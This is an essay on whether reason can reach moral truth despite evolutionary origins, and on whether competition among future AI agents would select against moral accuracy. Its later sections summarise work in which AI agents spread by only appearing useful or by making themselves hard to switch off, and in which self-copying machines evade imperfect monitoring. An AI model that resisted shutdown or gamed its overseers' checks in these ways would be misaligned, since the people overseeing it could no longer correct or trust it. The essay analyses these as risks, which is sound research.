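In *The Expanding Circle*, Singer (1981) compared starting to reason with stepping onto an escalator whose top is out of sight. One of his examples is counting. According to one report, baboons stay away from a thicket if four hunters go in and three come out, but larger numbers fool them. Early humans who could count a little better than this presumably had an advantage. Sharing out nuts then led people to division and fractions, and measuring land led them to geometry and irrational numbers, which hunters did not need.

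Ethics could have developed similarly. Suppose a woman takes nuts that another member of her tribe gathered, but says nobody may take hers. The others will ask what the difference is and won't accept "it benefits me", so she has to offer a reason that could apply to anyone, such as that the best warriors deserve more. Once people are used to giving such reasons within the tribe, someone can ask why the tribe's interests should matter more than those of other tribes. "Because it's our tribe" is no better an answer than "it benefits me" was. Singer thinks that consistent reasoners will end up giving equal weight to the similar interests of every being that can feel.

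The successors could get off the escalator of reason much earlier. The rule "keep promises to anyone who can retaliate" doesn't favour any particular agent, and those who accept it must agree that others may break promises to them if they ever become powerless. The warrior's reason is impartial in the same limited way. In 1981, Singer treated rival moral principles as personal preferences, to be weighed equally against everyone else's. He gave up this argument in an afterword to the 2011 edition. Each of us is in fact one among many, but the claim that our interests are no more important than other people's is a moral one and needs its own support. He now thought that if there were no moral truths for reason to discover, our conclusions could be based only on our own desires.

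### A belief that selection would not have produced

One candidate for such a truth is the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick's principle of universal benevolence, which says that we should care about anyone else's good as much as our own, unless theirs is smaller or harder for us to know or bring about. Sidgwick thought that reason could grasp a few moral axioms, including this one, much as it grasps those of mathematics.

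Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Singer defended this principle against Street in a 2012 article. They accept her argument for most moral beliefs, as Davies (2015) explains in an unpublished draft. But anyone who cared as much about strangers as about their own children would tend to leave fewer descendants, so selection can't have favoured universal benevolence directly. De Lazari-Radek and Singer suggest that reasoning comes as a package. Humans could not have evolved the useful parts without also becoming able to do advanced mathematics and grasp moral truths. They propose that an intuition is as reliable as it can be if it passes three tests:

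- Careful reflection leads to the conviction that it is self-evident.
- Other careful thinkers independently agree.
- There is no plausible explanation of it as the result of evolution, or of some other process that doesn't track the truth.

They think universal benevolence passes all three tests, but that egoism, the view that each person should pursue only their own good, fails the third. *Doing Our Best for Hedonistic Utilitarianism* (Singer and de Lazari-Radek, 2016) describes this argument as persuasive but not decisive.

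Derek Parfit's version starts from reasons for belief. His example, which Singer reports in his afterword, is that if we know an argument is valid and has true premises, we have decisive reason to accept its conclusion. Parfit thinks this is neither true by definition nor something we learn by observation. If so, anyone who accepts Street's argument because it seems sound already relies on a normative truth. Perhaps the ability that lets people respond to reasons for belief also lets them recognise reasons for action. However, our ancestors stood to gain from responding correctly to evidence, and it is less clear that they gained anything from being right about what they owed to strangers.

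Parfit also disagrees with de Lazari-Radek and Singer about what we can learn through reason. He imagines a shipwreck in which you can save either yourself or a stranger who would live slightly longer. Parfit thinks you have sufficient reason to save yourself, while they think you have most reason to save the stranger.

### Street on contaminated reflection

Street anticipated the hope that reflection could correct our values, as a compass and some steering can correct a boat's course. She agrees that reflection has changed human values a great deal, but she thinks the comparison works only if reflection is itself free of distortion. People can question one value only by relying on others. For example, someone who decides that it is wrong to favour their own group may rely on the judgement that suffering matters equally wherever it occurs. If selection distorted the values people started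 with, it also distorted the ones they use to make corrections, which Street compares to sorting through contaminated materials with contaminated tools.

Reflection could make moral judgments less accurate if the intuitions it relies on are mostly wrong. Suppose someone settles each moral question by consulting three intuitions and going with the majority. If each intuition has a 70 percent chance of being right, independently of the others, the majority is right 78 percent of the time. If each has a 30 percent chance, the majority is right only 22 percent of the time. If the three always make the same mistakes because they have the same cause, consulting all three is no better than consulting one.

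Street also answers the by-product argument by asking how the underlying ability relates to moral truth. If the two are unrelated, it would be an astonishing coincidence for the ability to reveal moral truths. She thinks grasping them would take a specialised and sophisticated ability, comparable to the human eye, which nobody believes arose as a side effect of selection for something unrelated. If instead the underlying ability already included some basic grasp of moral truth, the realist must explain why selection favoured that.

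Defenders of the argument can reply that reasoning is not specialised in the way an eye is. As Davies puts their case, evolution was more likely to produce a general ability to reason than one that reached only useful conclusions. This seems a good explanation of how people came to think about ethics, but it doesn't explain why they would get the answers right. Hauskeller makes a similar objection in *Lazari-Radek and Singer on the Objectivity of Ethics* (2015). If people believe in universal benevolence because of a general ability that evolved for other purposes, that ability already explains the belief, and we don't need to add that the belief is true.

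### Can reflection correct its starting points?

Street's argument is compatible with correcting some moral judgements. If two of a person's judgements contradict each other, at least one is false, and reflection can reveal the conflict. Non-moral information can also help. Someone who already thinks pain matters, and then learns that fish feel it, has a reason to change how they treat fish.

Singer thinks people can even use information about where their intuitions come from to assess them. Most people would divert a runaway trolley so that it killed one person instead of five, but would not push a stranger off a footbridge to stop it. The psychologist Joshua Greene scanned people's brains while they considered such cases. Areas associated with emotion were more active when people thought about personal violence, such as pushing the stranger. The minority who approved of pushing showed more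 activity in areas associated with cognition. Singer concludes that the usual reluctance is an old emotional response to violence at close range. He thinks it doesn't matter morally whether a way of killing was available a million years ago or only in the last two hundred years. But the brain scans alone don't establish that the reluctance can be dismissed. Singer also needs the judgement that the method of killing doesn't matter, and Street would ask where that judgement came from.

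So a lot depends on whether any principles are evident to reason alone. One difficulty is that selection doesn't obviously explain egoism either. Crisp (2025), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, argues that we should expect selection to produce concern for oneself and one's relatives, rather than pure selfishness. If universal benevolence gains support from the lack of an evolutionary explanation, egoism might too. Singer and de Lazari-Radek reply that pursuing one's own interests usually helps one leave descendants, whereas sacrificing them for strangers usually doesn't. This is probably true, and it makes egoism more suspect than universal benevolence.

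*Evolution and Impartiality* (Kahane 2014) raises an objection that seems to me more serious. Universal benevolence requires us to give equal weight to everyone's good, but it doesn't specify what is good for anyone. Most people would start with the absence of pain. Yet few beliefs are easier to explain by selection than the belief that pain is bad, since creatures that enjoyed being injured would have been less likely to survive. By the third test, we should therefore stop relying on that belief. We might be left promoting things that selection gave nobody a reason to want, such as a life of celibate contemplation. Parfit seems to think that the badness of pain is also plausible on independent reflection. But as Kahane points out, many people would say the same about giving priority to their own children.

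One of the axioms from which Sidgwick derives universal benevolence is that nobody's good matters more than anyone else's from the point of view of the universe. Davies finds this ambiguous, because it would be true if everyone's good mattered equally, but also if nobody's good mattered at all. The successors could accept the axiom on the second reading and carry on ignoring animals.

### Do powerful civilisations need philosophy?

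If moral insight comes with intelligence, perhaps competition would favour it after all. Wei Dai suggested something like this in a comment on Buhler (2023), *What the Moral Truth might be makes no difference*, which argues that powerful civilisations probably won't act on the moral truth. Dai thinks there may be an activity, "doing philosophy", that can uncover all kinds of philosophical truths, and that no civilisation can become truly powerful without being able to do it and being generally motivated by the results. Dai's evidence is that philosophy seems to have helped the West become dominant, for example by inventing logic and science. But Dai is very unsure about the idea and admits to having little notion of what doing philosophy involves.

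Buhler had not seriously considered this possibility and became somewhat less confident as a result. Powerful civilisations might be good at recognising a moral truth, accepting it and acting on it. But their power wouldn't make it more likely that a moral truth exists or that anyone can find it. Buhler also thinks Dai's suggestion requires the orthogonality thesis to be almost completely false. According to this thesis, almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Buhler still expects some extremely powerful agents to have simple goals such as expansion for its own sake, perhaps because their values drifted after they became powerful. Another commenter objected that the West became dominant through conquest and genocide, and that science helped by providing better boats and firearms.

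Dai's suggestion is most plausible if philosophy is a single skill. *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives* describes a realist and internalist possibility in which very large civilisations discover how to make decisions, what to believe before seeing any evidence, and what to prefer. But these discoveries would not be equally useful. A civilisation that made decisions badly would lose wars and waste resources, while one that was wrong about how to treat animals might lose nothing. The successors could therefore be excellent at some parts of philosophy and hopeless at ethics. They could also be good at ethics without being motivated to act on it.

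### Proofs and moral arguments

Mathematics is the best example of an ability that has gone far beyond what our ancestors needed. AI systems have now taken it further, proving major open conjectures in 2026. A program called Lean can check a proof step by step if it is written in a formal language.

Someone who thinks that training has given an AI system strange ideas about mathematics can still run its proofs through a proof checker. If a proof passes, it hardly matters how the system came up with it. This is a large part of why few people worry that human mathematicians have brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. People do worry about the origins of moral beliefs, because there is no agreed way to check whether those beliefs are true.

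A program like Lean could check whether a moral conclusion follows from its premises. For example, if every being that can suffer deserves concern, and pigs can suffer, then pigs deserve concern. But the successors would reject the first premise, and Lean can't check whether it is true. Mathematicians also have to start from axioms, but as Clarke-Doane argues, they can study several systems without choosing between them. The successors, however, have to decide how much to spend on animals.

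Without a reliable check, greater intelligence may mainly produce more arguments that seem convincing. Suppose one in a thousand of the moral arguments an AI system produces is sound, and its judges accept 90 percent of the sound ones and 10 percent of the others. Fewer than one in a hundred of the accepted arguments will be sound. A perfect checker would pick out all the sound arguments, however many bad ones the system produced.

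The closest thing ethics has to a check is probably de Lazari-Radek and Singer's second test, whether careful thinkers independently agree. Crisp has moved closer to their view since 2012. He imagines one planet whose inhabitants give up good things for no reason and another whose inhabitants are completely unselfish. He finds the first group's rationality more doubtful. But he thinks philosophers should suspend judgement when equally competent people disagree, and that agreement in ethics looks as distant as it did a century ago. AI systems that learned from the same texts might agree more, but their agreement would not be independent.

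This matters for attempts to train AI systems to reason about ethics. Developers can reward a model for correct answers in mathematics or programming, and some of what it learns should carry over to ethics, such as noticing contradictions and working out what a principle implies. But nobody has a list of correct moral premises. If developers use people's opinions instead, the model may learn to say what people find convincing. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025), Danica Dillion and colleagues found that Americans rated ethical advice from the model GPT-4o as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than advice from *The Ethicist*, a *New York Times* column. But a model that shared its readers' moral mistakes might have been rated just as highly. The successors would have even less chance of being corrected, because the agents judging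 their arguments would be other successors, who don't care about animals either.

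## Is past moral change evidence of convergence on truth?

History might provide indirect evidence about moral premises, which nobody can check the way Lean checks a proof. If societies that once disagreed about slavery, torture and the status of women have come to hold similar views, they may have been discovering the same moral truths. The successor population might then discover them too.

Michael Huemer defends the historical part of this argument in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* (2016). By liberalism he means a broad outlook rather than a political programme. Liberals in this sense regard people as moral equals, respect the dignity of individuals, and oppose gratuitous violence and coercion. Huemer thinks nearly every country has become more liberal, slowly for thousands of years and much faster in the last two hundred.

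| Area | Earlier | When Huemer wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Killing | 10 to 30 percent of all deaths in early societies | Far less common |
| Murder in Europe | About 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 | About 3 |
| Torture | An accepted way to investigate crimes | No longer accepted in Europe and most of the world |
| Slavery | Legal in many societies | Illegal in every country |
| Democracy | No real democracies in 1800, by modern standards | About half of all countries |

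He adds that women began to win the vote in many countries around 1920, and that the British and French empires collapsed within a few decades. He thinks Britain had the power to keep its empire, but had more of a conscience than earlier conquerors.

Like some critics of Street, Huemer thinks these changes were too fast for genetic evolution. American racists, for example, had presumably not begun to have fewer children just before segregation ended in the 1960s. Culture can change quickly enough, but he thinks a purely cultural explanation relies on coincidence. If industry made slavery unprofitable, for instance, something else must have made votes for women popular, and another cause must have made war seem less glorious, yet all these changes happened to fit a single coherent outlook.

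His own explanation is that a few people in each generation are slightly less biased than their neighbours. They notice some of their society's moral errors, though rarely all of them. John Locke argued for religious toleration in 1689 but would not extend it to atheists, because he thought they had no reason to keep their promises. Reformers tend to be intelligent, so they argue well and often have influential jobs. They persuade enough people for the next generation to start from a better position.

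Huemer accepts that moral facts cause nothing, so the injustice of slavery did not cause anyone to abolish it. But if people's moral beliefs tend to become more accurate, and slavery is unjust, we could have predicted that people would eventually recognise the injustice and end it. In that sense, he says, the injustice explains abolition. A debunker will doubt that moral beliefs tend to become more accurate, so Huemer needs to show that nothing else explains the trend equally well.

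In their essay for Forethought, MacAskill and Moorhouse question whether the trend is progress. We judge the past by values that history gave us, so we should expect earlier values to look worse the less they resemble our own. Huemer partly answers this by arguing that liberal values oppose the biases we would expect evolution and culture to produce, such as favouritism towards one's own group. His argument is close to de Lazari-Radek and Singer's third test for intuitions, and it works only if liberalism has no good debunking explanation.

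### Explanations without moral truth

Cofnas (2019), in *A debunking explanation for moral progress*, attributes this progress mainly to self-interest. Most people dislike being bullied and make rules against it when they can. Nomadic foragers, from the Amazon to the Australian outback, do not let one man give orders to another, and they have strict rules about sharing meat. Cofnas thinks their ancestors joined forces against dominant males. Farming later supported populations too large to manage without hierarchies, and farming societies wiped out or absorbed the foragers. Ordinary people still disliked oppression, but a king with an army is much harder to overthrow than a strong man in a camp. On this account, modern liberalism is partly a return to the more equal arrangement of forager societies.

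One group's success could also inspire others. An enslaved woman named Bett heard a public reading of the Massachusetts constitution in 1780, including its statement that all men are born free and equal. She sued for her freedom and won. Olympe de Gouges answered the French Revolution's declaration of the rights of man with a declaration of the rights of woman. Cofnas asks why the original revolutionaries applied equality only to themselves if they had recognised a moral truth about it.

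He also shows that the decline in violence is weaker evidence of changing values than it seems. The American murder rate fell by about half between the 1990s and the late 2010s, though Americans had hardly become more opposed to murder. Archaeologists have found signs of violent injury on 13.4 percent of the skeletons of Native American hunter-gatherers who lived before Columbus, but on only 2.7 percent of Incan, Aztec and Mayan ones. This is probably because states were better at keeping the peace, rather than because people discovered that murder was wrong when they began to live in states.

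According to Cofnas, safer lives made people more sensitive to violence and more ready to empathise with others. He agrees that sympathy helped to end slavery but denies that it is a way of detecting moral truth, because natural selection can explain it through the advantages of helping relatives and returning favours. He concludes that realists and anti-realists should both expect societies to become more liberal, so the trend alone does not support either view.

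*Explaining historical moral convergence* (Hopster, 2019) gives a more direct answer to the charge of coincidence. The changes on Huemer's list influenced one another. For example, the American movements for racial and sexual equality both appealed to rights, and arguments and tactics spread between them. Societies also influenced one another. Governments negotiated the Universal Declaration of Human Rights through the United Nations, shortly after a war that had affected most of them.

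Arvan (2021), in *From Rational Self-Interest to Liberalism*, accepts most of Cofnas's history but questions his assumption that people who pursue their own interests are not tracking moral truth. Some philosophers, including Thomas Hobbes, have held that moral truths are truths about what people must do to achieve their own ends. On this view, if oppression eventually provokes revolt, people who become liberal to avoid revolt have found moral truth by pursuing their own interests. Arvan adds that we can test such theories against history, because they predict how agreement will come about. David Gauthier, for instance, starts from the harm that unrestrained markets do to people and argues that it is rational to limit this harm by a fair bargain.

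Arvan calls this view realism, but it isn't realism in Street's sense, because moral truths depend on what agents want. It also offers little to the powerless. Arvan admits that some tyrants and slaveholders may have gained from oppression all their lives, so it is unclear what reason they had to stop.

### Observations that would separate the explanations

Huemer and Cofnas both predict more liberal societies, so we need cases where their predictions differ. A good test is whether values change in favour of people who can't push for the change themselves. Change against the interests of the powerful is a weaker test. For example, the World Values Survey asks people in many countries about their values, and in a talk for it the political scientist Christian Welzel concludes that autocracies weaken the liberal attitudes that come with economic development but cannot eliminate them. This is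 bad for autocrats but good for their subjects, so Cofnas would expect it too.

Abolition partly passes this test, since many abolitionists were free people with little to gain. But people had questioned slavery long before the abolitionist movement gained strength. Hopster cites historical work by Pleasants, who argues that abolitionists succeeded only once wage labour offered a competitive alternative. *The dynamics of moral progress* also treats changes in people's social and economic circumstances, and in what they can know, as the main cause of progress. Huemer could reply that the early critics saw the truth and had to wait for others to accept it. Even so, economic change would have largely determined when that truth affected practice.

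Animals are a harder test because they can't organise at all. Cofnas notes that concern for their welfare has grown in much of the world. Huemer would expect this, but empathy could also explain it. People's treatment of animals, however, has worsened. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that factory farms did not exist in 1900 and now slaughter more than 70 billion land animals a year. Huemer would have better evidence if people came to care about chickens as much as about dogs, because chickens seem to feel pain and fear but most people find it harder to empathise with them.

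Another test is whether unconnected societies change in the same way. Suppose a society has a 60 percent chance of becoming more liberal if liberalism is true, and a 40 percent chance if it isn't. One society's change then multiplies the odds that liberalism is true by 1.5. Ten independent changes multiply the odds by about 58. If nine of the societies copied the tenth, the ten changes together multiply the odds by only 1.5.

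MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect that much of the agreement came from a single wave of influence. Britain pressured many countries to give up slavery, and Germany and Japan embraced democratic values after losing the Second World War. If Germany had won, or the Soviet Union had won the Cold War, modern values might have been much more authoritarian. This suspicion fits European surveys from 1990 to 2014, in which Akaliyski and Welzel (2020, *Clashing Values*) found that support for liberal values diverged along the continent's new geopolitical divide after communism collapsed.

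Foragers on different continents are probably the closest we have to independent cases, and they did agree on equality among the men of a group. But they were often ruthless towards outsiders. In the societies Cofnas discusses, war accounted for between 8 and 59 percent of male deaths. So the part of liberalism they agreed on protected most of the people who made the rules.

Another test is whether liberal values would survive after they stopped being useful. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that industrial societies may have become liberal because liberal societies did better economically. Trade may have added to the pressure, since it is easier to do business with people who share one's standards. If AI makes human labour worthless, some of these incentives could disappear or reverse. If societies then kept liberalising for several generations, that would be strong evidence that people had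 been responding to something besides incentives. A rapid return to hierarchy would suggest that incentives had caused most of the earlier liberalisation.

### The trend since the 1990s

Recent surveys make the trend look less universal. The World Values Survey began its eighth round in 2024, so the best long-run comparisons end shortly before then. In *Why the Future Is Democratic*, Welzel sees a deep cultural shift in decades of the survey's results. He argues that economic development encourages people to think for themselves rather than accept authority, which favours liberal democracy.

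How much support for gender equality has grown depends on whether one averages over countries or people. Akaliyski, Bowen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic processes constrain global growth in gender egalitarianism*, combined this survey with a European one to cover 78 countries, home to about 86 percent of the world's adults. They scored people from 0 to 100 on their agreement that women should have an equal right to work, that university matters equally for boys and girls, and that women make equally good political leaders. Between 1995 and 2022, the score in the average country rose from 52.1 to 62.5, but the score of the average person in the world rose only from 52.7 to 55.2.

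Support for equality fell in sub-Saharan Africa, in West and South Asia, and in the mainly Muslim countries of North Africa and nearby regions. It rose in the West, which was already more egalitarian, so the gap widened. Even where attitudes have changed most, the trend may not last. In *Traditional attitudes toward gender roles are increasing among young people*, Menkhoff and Wrohlich (2025) found that attitudes had become more egalitarian since the 1990s in almost all the countries they studied, but that the trend was weakening among young people.

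The global change was small partly because populations grew faster in less egalitarian countries. Akaliyski and colleagues estimate that if each country's share of the world's adults had stayed the same, the global score would have reached 57.0. Women with less egalitarian views also tend to have more children and have them earlier, and parents tend to pass on their views. This looks like selection against egalitarian values, though a fairly weak form, because children often disagree with their parents. The average country became more egalitarian anyway, so education, persuasion and changing circumstances must have outweighed any effect of fertility within countries.

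Democracy has also declined since Huemer described it as poised to take over the globe. The International Institute for Religious Freedom's *Democracy, Authoritarianism, and Religious Freedom* cites a 2025 report in which V-Dem, a project that measures democracy, counted 91 autocracies and 88 democracies, the first autocratic majority in more than twenty years. About 72 percent of people now live under autocracies, the highest share since 1978.

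Huemer compares ethics to science, where experts in Japan, Egypt and France agree about the age of the Earth once they have seen the evidence. People in most countries have now heard the case for equality between the sexes, yet their societies' views on it have been diverging. A few decades of setbacks don't refute a trend that lasted centuries, and Huemer never claimed that progress would be steady. He can blame bias for the divergence, but his theory predicts less the more often he does so.

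### From human history to competing agents

Even if Huemer is right about humans, his explanation may not apply to the successors. It requires people with better moral judgement to have more influence than average. Among the successors, an agent that spends money on animals leaves fewer copies, so its influence tends to shrink. Suppose such reformers are rare and leave 2 percent fewer copies per round than other agents. Their share of the population falls by about 1 percent a round if each wins over one other agent every 100 rounds, but grows by about 2 percent a round if each wins one over every 25 rounds. Moral insight could therefore spread despite selection against it, but only if the reformers were persuasive enough.

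Human reformers have had the advantage that their listeners shared most of their emotions and could imagine being in the victim's place. Hopster thinks reformers often succeed by exposing inconsistencies. For example, someone who condemns dog fighting but eats factory-farmed meat has to find a relevant difference between the two or change their mind. Agents with no experience of pain, however, might find it hard to imagine an animal's suffering. Agents who value promises only as a way to avoid retaliation would see a relevant difference between promises to those who can retaliate and promises to those who can't.

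Human history fits Railton's expectation of an uneven trend towards including groups that can mobilise. Women, enslaved people and colonised nations all helped win better treatment for themselves, so their history gives little reason to expect competing agents to respect anyone who can't resist. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry in particular about digital minds, which their makers could design to enjoy servitude and never complain. If the successors created such workers, and this were wrong even though the workers were content, no revolt would make the successors reconsider.

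## Would competition among future agents favour moral accuracy?

A reformer among the successors affects the population's values in two ways. It leaves fewer copies because it spends money on animals, but it may also change other agents' minds. The Price equation adds up both kinds of effect, so applying it to moral accuracy shows what would have to happen for competition to bring a population closer to the moral truth.

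### Selection and learning

Suppose there is a moral truth, and let a be an agent's moral accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1. An agent that answers 16 of 20 equally important moral questions correctly has an accuracy of 0.8. As before, w is the number of copies the agent leaves, but d is now the average difference between its copies' accuracy and its own. The change in average accuracy from one round to the next is

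Δā = Cov(w, a) / w̄ + E(w·d) / w̄

Leaving luck aside, the first term is the effect of selection, and it is negative if more accurate agents leave fewer copies. The second term gives more weight to agents with many copies. Learning makes it positive. Random copying errors make it negative if most of the agents' answers are right, because an error is then more likely to spoil a right answer than to correct a wrong one. The equation holds for any population, so it does not determine whether either term is positive.

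If half the agents have an accuracy of 0.8 and leave 1 copy each, while the other half have an accuracy of 0.4 and leave 1.1 copies on average, then average accuracy is 0.600 and average fitness is 1.05. The covariance is the average of fitness times accuracy, minus the product of the two averages, which is 0.62 − 0.63 = −0.01. Dividing by 1.05 gives a change of about −0.0095, so average accuracy falls to about 0.590 after one round. This change is small, but it compounds. The accurate agents' share of the population falls from half to about 28 percent after 10 rounds, and to less than 1 percent after 50.

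Learning could offset the loss. Average accuracy would stay at 0.600 in the first round if every copy were about 0.0095 more accurate than its parent, which is roughly one more right answer in every hundred questions. If only the accurate agents' copies improved, they would have to gain 0.02, since they make up a little less than half of the agents in the next round.

The loss from selection also shrinks as accurate agents become rare, while learning can continue. If every copy kept gaining 0.0095, the lineages that started at 0.4 would reach about 0.88 after 50 rounds. Nearly all agents would then be descended from ones that were wrong about most moral questions, but the population would be much more accurate than at the start.

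This encouraging result assumes that all lineages learn equally fast. If true moral beliefs reduce fitness, the lineages that learn will leave fewer copies than those that don't. Suppose everyone starts at an accuracy of 0.4, half the lineages gain 0.01 per round and the other half never learn. Fitness falls with accuracy at the same rate as before, so each gain of 0.01 lowers it by 0.0025 copies. Average accuracy rises to about 0.48 after 25 rounds, but by then the learners' share of the population is shrinking quickly. After 50 rounds they make up only about 5 percent of the population, and average accuracy has fallen back to about 0.43. Anyone who saw only the first 20 rounds would reasonably think that the population was making steady moral progress.

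Moral beliefs affect fitness only if they affect what agents do. An agent that thinks animals matter but gives up nothing for them can compete as well as one that thinks they don't. So how much moral accuracy disadvantages agents depends partly on how strongly their moral beliefs motivate them.

### Why accuracy might be costly

Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, argues that evolution's record of producing consciousness, reason and art is only weak evidence that it will keep producing good things, an expectation he calls the Panglossian view. If life died out on 99.9 percent of the planets where it appeared, before anyone evolved who could ask about its prospects, everyone who did ask would live on a planet where life had survived and would see a long history of success. Even if that success was inevitable, the conditions that produced it may not last.

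Bostrom imagines a future full of uploads, which are human minds copied onto computers. To save effort, they outsource their arithmetic, their choice of words and eventually their personal decisions to specialised modules. More efficient competitors gradually replace the uploads who insist on doing these things themselves. The result could be a rich and technologically advanced society in which nobody is conscious. In a second scenario the workers remain conscious, but those who do nothing but drudgery outcompete those who make time for friendship, humour and play.

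These scenarios are about whether valuable things survive, not whether anyone has true beliefs about them, but they suggest why true beliefs could be a disadvantage. An upload that recognised the value of its own consciousness would refuse some efficient upgrades that an upload without this belief would accept.

Some apparently useless traits and activities help animals reproduce. A peacock's tail shows that he is healthy enough to grow and carry it, and the successors' ancestors might have paid for art partly to show how rich they were. Bostrom doubts that the need for such displays would protect what we value. Agents that copy themselves have no mates to impress, and they could prove their wealth more cheaply by hiring an auditor than by commissioning a sculpture. Displays of wealth can also be worthless in themselves, as when Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest competed for status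 by publicly destroying their own property.

Bostrom also distinguishes between outcompeted agents that die out and those that survive as a shrinking share of a growing population. In the numerical example, the accurate agents leave one copy each, so their numbers never fall, even when they make up less than 1 percent of the population. Bostrom would still call this a disaster, because the other agents use up resources that could have served better purposes.

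Hendrycks makes a similar case about AI. He calls agents selfish if they spread their own information at others' expense, whether or not they intend to. Agents will spread if they are useful to their customers, but also if they only appear useful or have made themselves hard to switch off, and none of this requires them to be right about morality. Hendrycks points out that the number of generations matters more than the time they take, and that several generations of AI could fit into a few minutes. If each round took a minute, the accurate agents in the example would fall to 1 percent of the population within an hour.

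Some technologists would welcome such a process. Hendrycks quotes the AI scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who accepts that humans will not remain the "crown of creation" because he sees the universe moving towards greater complexity. Hendrycks replies that evolution often produces arms races, in which animals acquire better claws, shells and toxins but end up no better off. Bostrom gives the example of a plague that kills every mammal. The germ would have proved fitter, but nobody would think the outcome was good.

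### Denmark, France and the moral truth

Buhler's pessimism about powerful civilisations in *What the Moral Truth might be makes no difference* rests on seven conditions that they would have to meet to do what is objectively best:

1. A moral truth exists.
2. Agents are able to find and recognise it.
3. They find something that they take to be the moral truth.
4. They accept it, even if it seems very strange.
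5. They have not made a mistake about what it is.
6. They manage to act on it.
7. Their values never drift away from it.

Buhler thinks competition makes several of these conditions harder to meet. The values that spread will be those best suited to survival, replication and expansion, and Buhler sees no reason why true values should be especially suited to these. By itself, that suggests only that fitness and accuracy are unrelated. Their covariance would be about zero, so selection would neither reduce average accuracy nor remove copying errors.

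An example suggests that the covariance between moral accuracy and competitive success would be negative. Suppose Denmark wants to follow the moral truth, which is to maximise the balance of good over bad, while France just wants to occupy as much of space as possible. France can put everything into ships and weapons. Denmark also has to make sure that its colonies will do more good than harm, and it might decide to stay at home to avoid a terrible war. So France will probably end up with more territory.

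*The Grabby Values Selection Thesis*, a later essay in the same series, generalises the point. Other things being equal, we should expect the agents with the most resources to have values that encourage expansion. Competition between civilisations or within them could select for such values. Buhler expects competition within a civilisation to matter more, because there are more variants to select from, unless someone fixes the civilisation's values early.

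A commenter on the essay suggests that the strength of the effect depends on how many routes lead to the most advanced technology. A civilisation that refuses to create computer processes that suffer will fall behind if the only route involves creating them, but it can choose another route if there are many.

Buhler's seven conditions are also very strict. Another commenter points out that humans fail several of them and still occasionally do something because it is right. A population could fall well short of the moral truth and still be influenced by it. Buhler agrees, but replies that the more complicated the moral truth is, the further we should expect agents' actions to be from it.

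### When buyers can't see inside the machine

Customers might prevent selfish agents from spreading by refusing to buy them. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) models a market in which machines produce both consumer goods and copies of themselves. A machine's software determines how many copies it makes before it makes anything for people. Firms decide how much electricity each machine gets, so they can cut off a selfish machine if they can recognise it.

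In the efficient economy, h is 1, so each machine replaces itself and uses the rest of its electricity to make consumer goods. Ely and Szentes ask what happens if a copying error produces a few machines with a higher h.

If buyers can read the software, the market can keep the error from spreading. Machines with h above 1 can have a price of zero, in which case no firm gains by giving one enough electricity to make extra copies. If buyers know nothing about the software, every machine gets the same amount of electricity, and those that make extra copies become more common.

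The more realistic case is in between. Before buying a machine, firms see a slightly inaccurate measurement of how many machines its parent produced. Suppose the error is never larger than some amount a, and the market scraps machines whenever the measurement is above 1 + a, which an efficient parent could never produce. The deviant machines then multiply each round by at least

h × G(1 + a − h)

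where G(x) is the probability that the error is no larger than x. At h = 1 this equals 1. Raising h a little produces extra copies straight away but hardly increases the chance of getting caught, because errors close to the maximum are very rare.

For example, suppose the largest possible error is 0.1, and the probability density falls in a straight line from its peak at no error to zero at 0.1 in either direction. The market catches a machine that makes 1 percent too many copies only 0.5 percent of the time, so these slightly greedy machines increase by about 0.5 percent per round. It catches a machine that makes 5 percent too many copies 12.5 percent of the time, so those machines die out.

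Ely and Szentes prove that any inaccuracy in monitoring makes the efficient economy unstable. In the only stable outcome, machines make nothing except more machines, and people have nothing to consume.

Marginal Revolution's *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) welcomed the work for finally modelling some of these claims, and suggested relaxing its assumptions. One important assumption is that extreme errors are rare. If all errors up to 0.1 were equally likely, the market would catch the machine with 1 percent too many copies 5 percent of the time, and strict enough buyers could eliminate it. The proof shows which outcome is stable but does not estimate how long an economy would take to reach it.

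The machines in the model have no moral beliefs, but a similar problem could arise for customers who want to deal with moral agents. Suppose they boycott firms that neglect animals but can only roughly measure what firms spend on animals. An agent that spends slightly less than its peers will usually escape the boycott and leave more copies. If customers judge agents against typical spending, their standard will fall as typical spending falls.

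### When competition might favour accuracy

Although accuracy has looked like a disadvantage so far, Forethought describes a way in which competition could favour altruists. Most people would rather consume now than later. Altruists who care equally about future people have less reason to prefer this, so they may save more, and they may also have more children. If they start with 1 percent of the world's wealth and it grows by 5 percent a year while everyone else's grows by 3 percent, they will own half of the world's wealth after about 240 years.

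However, this selects for patience, and patient people can be badly wrong about what matters. One example is a miser who wants to own as many galaxies as possible in a million years. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that people may make the most important decisions before patient people have had time to prevail, and that it might even be right to care less about the future.

Another difficulty is that saved money doesn't help anyone until somebody spends it. Altruists' wealth grows more slowly once they start paying for animal welfare, so the ones who put it off longest become the richest. Selection for patience might therefore produce some very rich successors who sincerely intend to help animals but keep waiting for a better time.

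The same difficulty affects an argument by Carl Shulman, which *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* discusses as a reason to expect weaker selection. Shulman argues that agents who want the universe to contain many rich, happy lives would expand almost as fast as agents who only want to expand, because they could colonise first and create the happy lives later. This works if the race eventually ends. One reason to expect a small gap in speed is that nothing travels faster than light. A commenter points out that, with good enough engines, a slightly expansionist civilisation would spread nearly as fast as a fanatical one.

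Competition can also select against recklessness. Harris's paper *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* shows that whether a lineage takes over depends on its "lineage exponent", the geometric mean of its members' average fitness over many rounds, rather than on its success in a single round. Suppose a reckless lineage leaves 1.1 copies per agent in 19 rounds out of 20, but only 0.1 in the other round because of a disaster. Its ordinary average is 1.05, but its geometric mean is about 0.98, so a careful lineage that leaves exactly 1 copy per agent every round will eventually outnumber it.

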